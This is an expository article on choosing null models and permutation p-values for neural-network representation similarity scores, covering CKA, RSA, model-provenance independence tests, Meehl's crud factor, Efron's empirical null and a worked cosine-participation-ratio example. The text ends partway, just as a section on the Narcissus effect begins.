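# Choosing a null model that contains the nuisance factor, with examples from representation comparison

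## Null models and similarity scores

A null model is a procedure that generates data in which a claimed relationship is absent. Researchers who compare neural networks need one because similarity scores are rarely zero, even for unrelated networks. A layer with many units, a small set of test inputs or a search through many layers can raise a score by itself. The null model gives the scores to expect without the relationship, and an observed score can be interpreted only by comparing it with them.

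### Representations and the reasons for comparing them

A network passes each input through a series of layers, and each unit in a layer produces one number, its activation. For n inputs, the activations of a layer with d units form a matrix with n rows and d columns, which is the layer's representation of those inputs. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, treats a similarity measure as a function that takes two such matrices and returns one number. The matrices may have different numbers of columns, but their rows must match. Row 12, for example, must belong to the same input in both matrices, or to an image in one and its caption in the other.

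Researchers compare representations for several reasons. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) investigated whether networks that start from different random weights end up with similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) later argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models converge as they grow. Comparison can also help identify stolen models, because fine-tuning or pruning changes a model's weights, but its activations may still reveal its origin. *REEF* (2024) reported an average similarity of 0.9585 between a language model and the models derived from it, against 0.2361 for unrelated models. Neuroscientists show the same pictures to an animal and a network to test whether pictures that produce similar responses in a brain region also do so in the network.

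### Four scores

Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is among the most widely used. First subtract each column's mean, so that every unit averages zero over the inputs. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of units with units. Kornblith and colleagues point out that it equals a comparison of inputs with inputs: take the n-by-n matrix of inner products XXᵀ, multiply it entry by entry with YYᵀ, and add everything up. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, is therefore high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one representation also have a large one in the other. CKA ignores rotations and reflections of either representation and its overall scale, so it does not matter which unit is which. It might seem attractive to ignore more than this, say every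 invertible linear transformation. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score of that kind gives the same value for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Schütt, in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, describes it in three steps: measure how dissimilar the brain's responses are for each pair of stimuli, compute the same table of dissimilarities for each model and see how well it predicts the brain's, and then test the models against each other. The score itself comes from the middle step. In its common form it is

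RSA(X, Y) = ρ(d(X), d(Y))

where d(X) lists the dissimilarities of all n(n−1)/2 pairs of inputs in X (one minus the correlation between two rows, for example) and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. Nobody has to match neurons with units, which is why Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, could recommend it for comparing brains with models, brains with behaviour, and one species with another. With a rank correlation, RSA ignores how large the dissimilarities are and registers only their order.

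Mutual kNN looks at neighbourhoods. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in X, call the set N(i), and its k nearest neighbours in Y, M(i). Then

mutual kNN(X, Y) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

An input that keeps three of its ten neighbours contributes 0.3 to the score. The score ignores all distances, the order of the neighbours, and everything farther away than the k-th neighbour. Huh and colleagues preferred it to CKA for this reason, suggesting that how similar an orange is to Bill Gates may not matter much. The score does depend on k. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that it goes to 1 as k approaches the size of the whole set, since every input is then a neighbour of every other.

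Cosine similarity compares two single vectors, such as two directions in the activation space of one layer:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors. CKA is a related measure, which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes as the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices of inner products.

None of these formulas defines what counts as a high score. Klabunde and colleagues stress that there is no general ground truth for similarity that the measures should reproduce, and even unrelated data can score high. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) filled two matrices with independent random numbers, 200 rows by 8,192 columns, and obtained a CKA of 0.976. Random vectors with that many entries are nearly perpendicular, so each matrix of inner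 products has large numbers on its diagonal, where each input is paired with itself, and small ones elsewhere. CKA therefore rates two such matrices as similar whatever the inputs were. A corrected formula that leaves out the diagonal lowered the score to 0.001. That correction is specific to CKA, but a null model can correct for a misleading baseline in any score.

### From one shuffle to a p-value

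Under the null hypothesis, the claimed relationship is absent. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) take this to mean that two representations, X and Y, have no relationship beyond what their individual properties produce. They generate such data with a row permutation, which keeps X fixed and shuffles the rows of Y, so that each input's activations in X are paired with another input's activations in Y.

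Five inputs are enough to see how this works. Suppose that each network has a single unit, with these activations:

| Input | X | Y | Y after one shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

With one unit on each side, CKA is the squared correlation. Subtracting the mean, 3, turns X into −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and Y into −1, −2, 1, 0, 2. The products of the paired values add up to 8, and the squares in each column add up to 10, so the observed CKA is 8² / (10 × 10) = 0.64. The last column reorders Y, so that row 1 holds the activation for input 3, row 2 the activation for input 5, and so on. The products now add up to −6, which gives one null score, a CKA of 0.36.

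Each shuffle gives one null score, and together these scores form the null distribution. Five rows have only 120 possible orders, so we can compute the score for every one. The average CKA over the 120 orders is 0.25, which is the chance-level baseline, the score to expect if there is no relationship. Sixteen of the orders, including the original, score 0.64 or more, so the observed score of 0.64 is not unusual under the null, even though it looked high.

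The permutation p-value puts this into a number:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed score) / (K + 1)

where K is the number of null scores. In the example K is 119 and fifteen null scores are high enough, so p = 16/120, or 0.13. With a thousand inputs nobody can enumerate the orders, and researchers draw a random selection instead. Gröger and colleagues used 200 in their simulations.

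The added 1 stands for the real data, which under the null hypothesis are just one more arrangement. Many people leave it out, and Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculated how much this increases false alarms, the cases where a test reports a relationship that does not exist. A calibrated test with a 5% threshold raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases without a relationship. Without the 1, the rate for a test with 20 null scores is 2/21 by their formula, or about 9.5%. The problem is worse with many tests. In their example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, if no gene has any effect, about 30 will still get a p-value of exactly zero, which stays zero after any correction for multiple testing. With the 1, the smallest possible value is 1/(K + 1), or about 0.005 for 200 null scores. According to *Exact testing with random permutations*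 (2014), the formula with the 1 is exact if every shuffle gives a different arrangement and none gives back the original. When repeats can occur, p comes out slightly too large, which does not push the false alarm rate above the threshold.

A test also needs power, which is the probability of detecting a relationship that exists. With the five inputs, perfect agreement and perfect reversal both give a CKA of 1, so p cannot fall below 2/120, about 0.017. A test with a 1% threshold therefore cannot detect any relationship in these data, however strong. Gröger and colleagues found that with 128 inputs or more, false alarms stayed at or below 5% and power rose quickly as they strengthened a signal planted in both matrices.

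### Exchangeability

The p-value gives the rank of the observed score among the scores of the shuffled copies. This ranking is fair only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that when there is no relationship, the real data and their rearranged copies are equally likely. If X and Y are unrelated and the inputs are independent of one another, a colleague given all 120 versions of the small table could only guess which is the original.

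Now suppose the inputs are 200 sentences, ten from each of twenty documents, in document order. Sentences from the same document probably resemble each other in both networks, so in the original, both matrices have blocks of similar rows in the same places. Shuffling the rows of Y individually breaks up its blocks. The colleague could then easily pick out the original, and the p-value would be too small even if the networks shared nothing beyond the grouping by document. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee needs restricted shuffles when inputs are grouped. The same problem has a long history in the analysis of measurements taken over time.

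### A nuisance factor in everyday data

Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England and the mortality rate both fell. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) reports that the statistician Udny Yule correlated the two series in 1926 and got 0.9512. He called this a "nonsense-correlation". Any two series that move steadily in one direction will correlate, whether they rise or fall and whatever they measure. The trend is a nuisance factor, meaning a property that changes the score but is not the relationship being claimed.

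Shuffling the years does not give a suitable null model, because it removes the steady decline as well as any relationship between the series. With 46 yearly values, the correlations of shuffled series have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so 0.95 lies more than six standard deviations out. That looks like overwhelming evidence of a relationship, but the decline alone could have produced the score.

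A fairer comparison uses series that also drift. *No evidence for an association between gender equality and pathogen prevalence* (2022) correlated a yearly index of gender inequality with tens of thousands of other series. Some of these were running counts of heads minus tails in coin flips, which drift up or down for long stretches and cannot be connected with gender. More than 77% of these random series gave a correlation significant at the 1% level, where a valid test would give about 1%. Among 217 real series on meat production, the median correlation was 0.91 in absolute value. Compared with these results, a correlation like Yule's is unremarkable.

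*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* warns that slow drift of the recording probes can make unrelated signals look correlated, and it uses specially built null distributions for this reason. In comparisons of networks, the usual nuisance factors are layer width, the number of layer pairs searched, the inputs the networks share and the order of the samples.

### The order of work

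The choice of null model depends on the question, because "no relationship" can mean different things. Tang and colleagues compared seven language models, none of which derives from another, and found scores between 0.61 and 0.80 even with the corrected CKA. A score of 0.7 between two language models may therefore be far above chance without being evidence that one descends from the other. When Tang and colleagues used *REEF*'s settings and uncorrected CKA on their own choice of models, unrelated pairs averaged 0.718, far above the 0.2361 reported in *REEF*. Proving descent requires showing that a score is unusual compared with those of unrelated models.

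The next step is to list the nuisance factors, which are everything that could change the score even if the claimed relationship were absent. A suitable null model keeps all of these factors and removes only the relationship. For example, a row permutation keeps the width of both matrices but destroys the order of the rows it shuffles, so it can work when width is the only nuisance factor but fail when row order is one too.

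The test should be checked before anyone looks at the main result. The check consists of running the whole procedure on unrelated data to count false alarms, then planting a relationship of known strength to count how often the test finds it. The final report should give the score, its baseline, the p-value, the number of null scores and what the null model kept. For the five inputs above, it would give a CKA of 0.64, a baseline of 0.25 and p = 0.13 from all 119 other orders of the rows, and state that the null model kept each network's activations unchanged and removed only their pairing.

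## Deciding whether the question is about chance or about unusualness

A high similarity score can support the claim that two representations have something in common, however little, or the claim that they have more in common than such representations usually do. People often quote a single p-value for both claims, but each requires a different comparison. To test whether there is any relationship, researchers compare the score with the chance-level baseline. To test whether the relationship is unusually strong, they use a test of unusualness, which ranks the score among the scores of ordinary cases of the same kind (the reference population).

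### One pair of models, two p-values

An invented example shows how much the two results can differ. A researcher has ten language models, which make 45 pairs. Before seeing any scores, she suspects that models A and B have a common origin. Their similarity score is 0.66. She shuffles the rows of B's representation 999 times, and the highest null score is 0.12. Since no null score reaches 0.66, p = (1 + 0)/(999 + 1) = 0.001, and A and B are almost certainly related in some way.

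She then computes the scores of the other 44 pairs and finds that nine are higher. The same formula, with the other pairs in place of the shuffled copies, gives (1 + 9)/(44 + 1), or about 0.22. Both numbers are correct. All ten models learned from human language, and permuting the rows destroys everything that two models have in common for that reason. The 0.001 is therefore evidence that A and B share something. They share no more than many other pairs do, as the 0.22 shows. Neither result supports the suspicion that A and B have a common origin.

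The rank is also a much coarser measure. With more shuffles, the permutation p-value can go as low as the researcher likes, but with 45 pairs the rank cannot give a value below 1/45, or about 0.022. To get below 0.01, she would need at least 15 models (105 pairs). It also matters that she named the pair in advance, because some pair always ranks first. If she had picked A and B because they had the highest score, a value of 1/45 would have been guaranteed.

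The pairs are also not independent, since each model appears in nine of them. Suppose all nine scores higher than A and B's involve model C, whose activations happen to produce high scores with everything. Without C, A and B rank first among 36 pairs, and the value falls from 0.22 to 1/36, or about 0.028. The overlap does not make the ranking invalid, because if the ten models really are interchangeable, A and B are equally likely to take any place. But ten models make only five pairs with no model in common, and one odd model can change nine scores at once, so 45 overlapping pairs contain far less information than 45 separate ones would.

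### Matching the comparison to the claim

| Claim | What to compare the score with |
|---|---|
| The two representations share some structure | Shuffled copies of the same pair |
| The two models are more alike than such models usually are | Other pairs of the same kind |
| One model began from the other's weights | Unrelated models trained on similar data, or a null model that allows for shared data |
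| A model resembles a brain region as closely as another brain does | Scores between brains |

Choosing the wrong null model can cause errors in both directions. A score above chance cannot prove that two models are related by descent. Nor can an ordinary rank refute the claim that all large models represent sentences alike. If that claim were true, most pairs would have high scores, but a typical pair would still rank in the middle, so a test of unusualness would miss the similarity.

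### Testing whether two language models share an origin

Some claims about origin allow a more exact test. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models came from independent random initialisations, meaning that each began training from its own randomly drawn weights. A model fine-tuned from another does not meet this condition, because its training began from the other model's finished weights.

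Under their null hypothesis, the two models may have everything else in common, including their training text, and one may even have learned from the other's outputs. Models that learn from the same text come to resemble each other, so if the null hypothesis ruled out shared data, a sensitive test would reject it for nearly every pair of language models, including pairs whose developers never saw each other's weights. A small p-value would then not be evidence of copying.

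Zhu and colleagues generate null data by shuffling hidden units instead of inputs. Current language models are stacks of blocks, each containing a small network with a layer of hidden units between its input and output. Swapping hidden units 1 and 2, together with all the weights that lead into and out of them, changes the units' numbering but not what the block computes.

The argument that these shuffled networks are valid null data starts at initialisation. The weights of every hidden unit come from the same random distribution, so every order of the units is equally likely. Training then carries the order along. If the developer had started from the same weights with units 1 and 2 swapped, training would have produced the same final network with units 1 and 2 swapped. This property is equivariance:

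π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰))

where θ⁰ stands for the starting weights, A for the whole training process, including the data and their order, and π for a reordering of the hidden units. It follows that the trained network and its shuffled copies were equally likely results of training. They are exchangeable, and nobody has to train another network to obtain them.

An unrelated second model will be closer to the original than to its shuffled copies only by luck. If the second model is a fine-tune of the original, unit 17 in one still resembles unit 17 in the other, and the original pair is far closer than any shuffled pair. The p-value is again the rank of the original among its copies, with ties broken at random. The score must depend on the order of the units, as the distance between the two models' weights does. CKA would not work here because it ignores that order, so all the copies would tie with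 the original.

Equivariance holds for common training algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam because they treat all hidden units alike. It would fail if a developer set each unit's learning rate according to its number. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is a more realistic exception. Once the random choices are fixed, swapping two units changes which of them is off at a given step, and so changes the final network. Zhu and colleagues prove a second version of their theorem that covers dropout, and note that developers of language models rarely use it any more. The theorem makes no assumption about how the second model was made, so a developer who knows her own training procedure can test another model without knowing how it was trained.

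The main experiment used 21 public models with the architecture of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta. Six were base models trained from scratch, and the others were fine-tunes. They make 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. The test used the weight distance and 99 shuffled copies per pair, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.01, and all 69 related pairs had this value. The p-values of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be in a calibrated test.

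A floor of 0.01 is rather high for so many tests, since one or two of the 141 unrelated pairs should reach it by chance. Zhu and colleagues also used two scores without this limit. For each layer, they matched the hidden units of one model with the most similar units of the other, by weights or by activations, and measured how well the matching agreed with the original numbering. A standard formula gives the p-value without any shuffled copies, and they combined the results from all 32 layers. For every related pair, the combined p-value was about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, near the smallest positive number a computer can normally store. This included Llemma, a mathematical model that its developers made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on.

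Zhu and colleagues also trained two models with the same dataset and architecture but different starting weights and data order. They tested this pair with three scores at four points in training. The lowest of the twelve p-values was 0.06, so shared data did not cause a false alarm. The evenly spread p-values of the 141 unrelated pairs are better evidence that the test is calibrated, because this was a single pair trained on at most 18 billion tokens.

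Without the shuffled copies, the weight distance is much less reliable. Earlier work had dismissed it because some related models lay farther apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues obtained correct results from the same distance by comparing each pair with its own shuffled copies, which they suspect standardises the distances. A model with large weights, for instance, is far from both other models and their shuffled copies. Comparing the models' outputs did not work either. CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its next-token predictions than two independently trained models did from each other.

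The test cannot determine which model was copied from which. A fine-tune and its parent give a small p-value, and so do two fine-tunes of a third model.

### Why some relationship is nearly always present

The exact test works because hidden units have no natural order. Most claims about representations involve no such symmetry, so researchers have to estimate from data how strong an ordinary relationship is. Psychologists have long faced this problem. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl (1990) uses the term "crud factor" for the tendency of everything in the social sciences to correlate with everything else to some extent.

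Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had analysed a questionnaire from 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors, with items on family, school, career plans, leisure and religion. They cross-tabulated 15 variables in all 105 combinations, and every result was statistically significant. For example, 83% of Baptist children said that they enjoyed dancing, against 68% of Lutheran children. Meehl insists that the hypothesis of no relationship was false every time. With so many respondents, the differences are stable facts rather than false alarms, and each has causes, however tangled.

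Meehl then worked out how this affects the testing of theories. Suppose a psychologist picks a theory and two variables at random, and pretends that the theory predicts a positive correlation between the variables. The true correlation is 0.30 in one direction or the other. She splits her subjects at the median of one variable, which puts the two groups 1.6 standard deviations apart on it. On the other variable they should then differ by 0.30 × 1.6 = 0.48 standard deviations. With 37 subjects per group, which was typical of the journals Meehl looked through, the standard error is about 0.24, and she has a 64% chance of a significant result. Because she chose the direction at random, half of these results will go the wrong way, which leaves 32%. A theory with no connection to the facts will therefore pass about one test in three, rather than the one in twenty that the 5% threshold suggests.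 If the correlation is 0.40, the figure rises to 43%.

Networks that learned from similar data, like the variables in Meehl's questionnaire, nearly always have something in common, and with enough inputs a row permutation test will detect it. The result is correct, but we would expect it for almost any pair of such networks.

An effect's size alone is a poor guide to whether it is unusual. Orben and Lakens (2020) write in *Crud (Re)Defined* that researchers who mention the crud factor often do so to dismiss effects that are tiny but statistically significant. But ordinary relationships can also be strong. Meehl points out that the clinical scales of the MMPI, a widely used personality test, typically correlate at 0.35 to 0.40 with one another, although some describe nearly opposite conditions. Conversely, a mutual kNN score can be far above chance and still small in absolute terms. The only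 way to know what is ordinary in a field is to measure it, and Meehl admits that nobody had accurate figures for his own.

Meehl also discusses the objection that his calculation may be meaningless, because it assigns probabilities to the collection of all theories and all pairs of variables, which nobody can list. He replies that the ordinary 5% level refers to an equally vague collection, all the experiments that anyone might ever run, so whoever rejects one must give up the other. This is a good answer to a critic who uses significance tests, but it doesn't help in choosing a reference population. With networks, researchers can at least list the members, and readers can dispute the list. If the researcher with the ten language models had added pairs made up of a language model and an image model, A and B might have looked unusual merely because both process text.

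### Estimating what is ordinary

With hundreds of comparisons, we can estimate the distribution of ordinary results. Efron did this in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (2004) with data from 1,391 patients with HIV. For each pairing of six drugs with 74 sites on the viral genome, he calculated a z-value, which measures the evidence that the drug is linked to mutations at that site. If there is no link, the z-value should come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which he calls the theoretical null. The histogram of all 444 z-values had a large central peak, presumably from pairs with negligible links, but this peak had a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20. Efron calls the normal distribution with these values the empirical null.

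The difference changes the conclusions. A smooth curve through the histogram puts 6.37 cases near z = −3. The theoretical null accounts for 0.62 of them, or about 10%, so a case with this value looks like a discovery. The empirical null accounts for 3.90, or 61%, so the same case is probably ordinary. Over the whole dataset, 53 cases passed Efron's 10% limit with the theoretical null and 35 with the empirical null. In another dataset, which compared 3,226 genes in two genetic types of breast cancer, 35 genes passed with the theoretical null and none with the empirical null.

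A permutation does not settle which null distribution is right. Efron tried one on the HIV data by randomly pairing the patients' drug records with their mutations. The shuffled z-values had a standard deviation of 0.965, even farther from 1.20 than the theoretical value. Shuffling removes every link between drugs and mutations, including links that arise because patients on different drugs also differ in age, earlier treatment or years since infection. These hidden differences widen the distribution of the real z-values but not of the shuffled ones.

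Whether to remove these differences, and so which null distribution to use, depends on which effects the researcher considers worth reporting. If a difference would reappear in a repetition of the study and counts as part of the effect, Efron considers permutation a reasonable basis for the null. If it would change size and sign from one study to the next, it is noise, and he prefers the empirical null. He also prefers to call cases "interesting" rather than "significant". In his model of the HIV data, about 61% of the cases had no effect, 29% had a small effect and 11% had a large one. With enough patients, all the small effects would become significant too. If the small effects count as discoveries, there are about 174 cases to follow up, too many for a screening study. If they count as ordinary, the null distribution has a mean of −0.34 and a standard deviation of 1.19, almost exactly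 matching the empirical null.

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, gives an example from education. For each of 3,748 California high schools, a z-value compares the pass rates of advantaged and disadvantaged students on mathematics tests. The theoretical null, which assumes equal pass rates, clearly does not fit these data. When gaps are common, it is more useful to look for schools with an unusual gap than for schools with any gap. The theoretical null fits well for another dataset in the article, 6,033 genes from a prostate cancer study, so it does not always need correcting.

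### When the reference population contains the effect

A test of unusualness can miss a real effect if the reference population also contains that effect, because the effect then looks ordinary. For example, 69 of the 210 pairs in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues are related. Even if a score perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs, a fine-tune and its parent could rank 50th and get a value of 50/210, or about 0.24. A null model can fail in the same way if its artificial data retain the relationship under test.

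When researchers know which cases have the effect, they can leave them out. This would leave 141 unrelated pairs, and the same fine-tune would get 1/142, or about 0.007. When they do not know, Efron's method limits how much these cases can distort the null. It assumes that no more than 10% of the cases are interesting, and it uses only the central peak because most interesting cases lie in the tails. Efron calculated that even if 10% of the cases have real effects of the most unfavourable size, the standard deviation rises from 1 to only 1.04. Nearly 30% of the cases would have to be interesting for it to reach the observed 1.20. A simpler measure of spread, half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles, gives 1.47 for the same data because the real effects in the tails inflate it.

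This reply depends on the 10% assumption. Efron estimates that at most about 88% of the HIV cases are uninteresting (with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points), so even his main example is at the edge of the permitted range. The method also needs many cases, preferably more than a hundred, and 45 overlapping pairs are unlikely to show a clear central peak. With a small collection of models, it seems safer to choose the reference population by documented history and to remove known relatives before looking at any scores.

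### Ceilings

A score of 0.66 could be far from the best possible result or very close to it. To find out, researchers also need a ceiling, the highest score they could reasonably expect. In neuroscience, measurement noise sets one limit, because neurons respond somewhat differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and no model can predict the random part. Schütt therefore tests each model against both zero and the lower bound of this noise ceiling. A model can be significantly better than chance and still significantly below the ceiling.

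Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a different ceiling: how well one brain predicts another. Individuals differ even after correcting for noise, so it would be odd to demand that a model resemble one monkey more closely than a second monkey does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the correction a perfect score is 1, a model scores 0.54 and a second monkey scores 0.60. The model misses almost half of what there is to explain, but it reaches 90% of the ceiling set by the second monkey.

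The formal test compares the distances between every two animals with the distances between the model and each animal. A model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger, for example in their median. Feather and colleagues report that, on common benchmarks, models already reach about 90% of the consistency between animals for macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, and nearly as much for mouse visual cortex. They conclude that the field needs new benchmarks more than small improvements on existing ones. In primate dorsomedial frontal cortex, however, even the best models are far below the consistency between animals.

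Unlike an ordinary significance test, this test is easier to pass in a small study, because the model passes when the test finds no difference, and a small study rarely finds one. Three animals give three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. There are only 20 ways to divide six values into two groups of three, so a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.1. No model, however poor, could fail this part of the test at the 5% level. Requiring that the model's distances not be systematically larger offers some protection, but it would be better to use more animals and to state in advance how large a shortfall is acceptable.

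Researchers comparing two networks can get a similar ceiling by training the same network twice from different random weights. If two training runs of model A in the invented example scored 0.70 against each other, the 0.66 between A and B would be nearly as high as could reasonably be expected. If the two runs scored 0.95, A and B would differ in many respects that stay the same between runs of A.

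## Why the null must keep the nuisance factor

A permutation test and a test of unusualness compare the observed score with different things, but both can mislead when the comparison cases differ from the real data in more than the claimed relationship. We then can't tell which difference made the observed score stand out.

### The argument

Write R for the claimed relationship and N for a nuisance factor, such as the width of a layer.

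1. The score depends on R, on N and on luck.
2. To get a p-value, a researcher compares the observed score with scores from null data, in which R is absent.
3. If the null data also have a different N, a high observed score has two possible explanations besides luck: R is present, or N raised the score. A small p-value cannot separate them.
4. If the null data have the same N as the real data, N cannot explain the difference. Only R and luck remain, and the p-value measures how often luck would be enough.

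In the language of probability, the researcher has to condition on N. The p-value she needs is

p = P(S ≥ s | R absent, N = n)

where s is the observed score, S is the score of null data, and n is the value of N in the real data. A null model that ignores N replaces n with whatever value its procedure happens to produce.

Exchangeability leads to the same rule, because the real data and copies with a different N are not equally likely even when R is absent. More data then make a false positive for R more likely, because the test detects the difference in N more reliably.

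Calling a null "random" does not specify which properties of the data it keeps. The ecologists Colwell and Winkler made this point in 1984, writing that the test compares the data with "patterns generated by a particular model of the world" (quoted in McClain et al., 2007). But the model need not keep every property. A null for cosines, for example, can use vectors of any length, because length does not affect a cosine.

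### A cosine of 0.30

Suppose a researcher finds two directions in a network's layer, one for whether a sentence is true and one for whether it is polite. The layer has 4,096 units, and the cosine between the directions is 0.30. She wants to know whether the network links truth with politeness.

The simplest null model draws pairs of isotropic random vectors, which vary equally in every direction. Their cosines have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Her cosine is 19 standard deviations from the mean, which seems to rule out chance.

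But activations rarely vary equally in every direction, and directions computed from them inherit the imbalance. To see how this affects the cosine, treat u and v as independent random vectors with mean zero and the same covariance matrix. Choose the axes along the eigenvectors of this matrix, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances λ₁, λ₂, and so on. The inner product u·v is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ. Each product has mean zero and variance λᵢ², and the products are uncorrelated with one another, so the variance of u·v is Σλᵢ². The squared length of each vector is Σλᵢ on average. Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives

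Var(cos) ≈ Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)² = 1 / PR

where PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², an estimate of how many dimensions carry the variance. Three dimensions with variances 3, 3 and 3 have a participation ratio of 81/27 = 3. With variances 7, 1 and 1 it is 81/51, or about 1.6, because one dimension dominates. An isotropic null has the highest participation ratio possible, 4,096 in this layer, and therefore the narrowest spread of cosines.

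The next table shows what happens if unrelated directions in the layer really have a lower participation ratio. The last column gives the false alarm rate of a test that uses the isotropic null and a 5% threshold.

| Participation ratio of the data | Standard deviation of the cosine | Distance of 0.30 from zero, in standard deviations | False alarms with the isotropic null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 19 | 5% |
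| 1,000 | 0.032 | 9.5 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 92% |

The isotropic test rejects the null when a cosine is more than about 0.031 (1.96 × 0.0156) from zero. With a participation ratio of 10, the test wrongly flags about 92% of unrelated pairs, and even a cosine of 0.30 is quite ordinary among them.

These figures assume that the cosine is normally distributed, and the formula replaces each squared length with its average. Both approximations are rough when the participation ratio is low. If ten dimensions carry equal variance and the rest carry none, the error is small, and the exact false alarm rate is 93%. If instead one dimension carries 30% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 11 and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.30, but the true value for normally distributed vectors is about 0.22. The true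 value is lower because a vector with a large coordinate in the dominant dimension is also long, and dividing by its length reduces the cosine. The isotropic test still raises a false alarm for roughly 80% of unrelated pairs.

Rescaling every vector to length 1 before computing the covariance makes the formula exact if the rescaled vectors average to zero. If their mean is not zero, unrelated vectors have positive cosines on average, and the null has to keep that mean too. For real language models, researchers can draw random directions with the same covariance as the activations instead of relying on one summary number.

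### Text by machines and by people

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) used both an isotropic null and one that keeps the geometry in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They studied retrievers, networks that turn queries and passages into vectors and rank the passages by their inner product with the query. Some retrievers rank text by a language model above human text with the same meaning. To find out why, Huang and colleagues subtracted the vector of each human passage from the vector of its machine-written counterpart, then compared the average difference with the direction from irrelevant passages to relevant ones. If the two directions align, a retriever that has learned to favour relevant passages will also tend to favour machine-written ones.

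Huang and colleagues' vectors have 768 entries, so under the isotropic null the cosines of random pairs have a standard deviation of 0.036, and more than 99.7% of them fall within 0.108 of zero. Most of the cosines they measured were outside this range. But they caution that retrievers' vectors are not isotropic, and they treat the range only as a reference. If the participation ratio were 30, for example, three standard deviations would be 0.55.

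One passage in the paper's appendix suggests that the isotropic null fits poorly. The passage's difference vector has a cosine of −0.22 with the average direction of its dataset, where the mean cosine is 0.15. If the passages differed from this mean only by isotropic noise, −0.22 would be about ten standard deviations away. The passage may be a real exception rather than noise, but the isotropic null accounts for neither exceptions nor noise this large.

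For a fairer comparison, Huang and colleagues kept all the difference vectors and reversed a random selection of them, so that some pointed from machine to human text and others the opposite way. If machine writing had no consistent direction, each vector would be as likely as its reverse, and the data would be exchangeable under these sign flips. Flipping a vector preserves its length and the line it lies along, so unequal variance affects the null scores as much as the observed ones. The conclusion held under this better null in one retriever, DRAGON, where the observed scores were far above those from 1,000 rounds of flips in all three tests: consistency within datasets, consistency across datasets and alignment with the relevance direction.

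The sign flips may still have removed one nuisance factor. Three of the fourteen datasets use the same collection of passages, but the test flips signs independently in each dataset. Any passages these datasets share could raise the agreement between them in the real data but not in the null. Only 3 of the 91 dataset pairs are between these three, so the shared passages can add at most about 0.03 to the average cosine across datasets.

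### Too much of the nuisance factor

A null model can also exaggerate N, which reduces power. Suppose the data have a participation ratio of 1,000, but the null concentrates all the variance equally in ten dimensions. A 5% test then rejects the null only for cosines beyond about 0.60. It will almost never detect a real relationship that produces cosines around 0.30, even though such cosines are more than nine standard deviations from chance in these data. The test also raises almost no false alarms, so checking only the false alarm rate would not reveal the problem.

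A null can accidentally be made too wide when a researcher estimates the participation ratio from a small sample. A covariance matrix computed from 100 vectors has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so its participation ratio cannot exceed 100. Even if the true distribution is isotropic in 4,096 dimensions, the estimate will be about 98. A null built from this estimate has a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.016, so a cosine of 0.15 will look ordinary even though it is nearly ten standard deviations from zero under the correct null.

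The null must be right at each value of N, not only on average. Suppose half the layers in a collection have a participation ratio of 10 and half have 1,000, and a single null pools unrelated pairs from all of them. The test rejects cosines above 0.52 in absolute value and has a false alarm rate of 5% over the whole collection. But the rate is 10% in the layers with low participation ratios and almost zero in the layers with high ones, where the test also misses a cosine of 0.30. Conditioning on N means using a separate null for each kind of layer.

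### The Narcissus effect

A null that keeps as much as possible fails if it also keeps R, just as a test of whether something is unusual fails when the reference population contains the effect. Ecologists learned this in a long dispute about birds.

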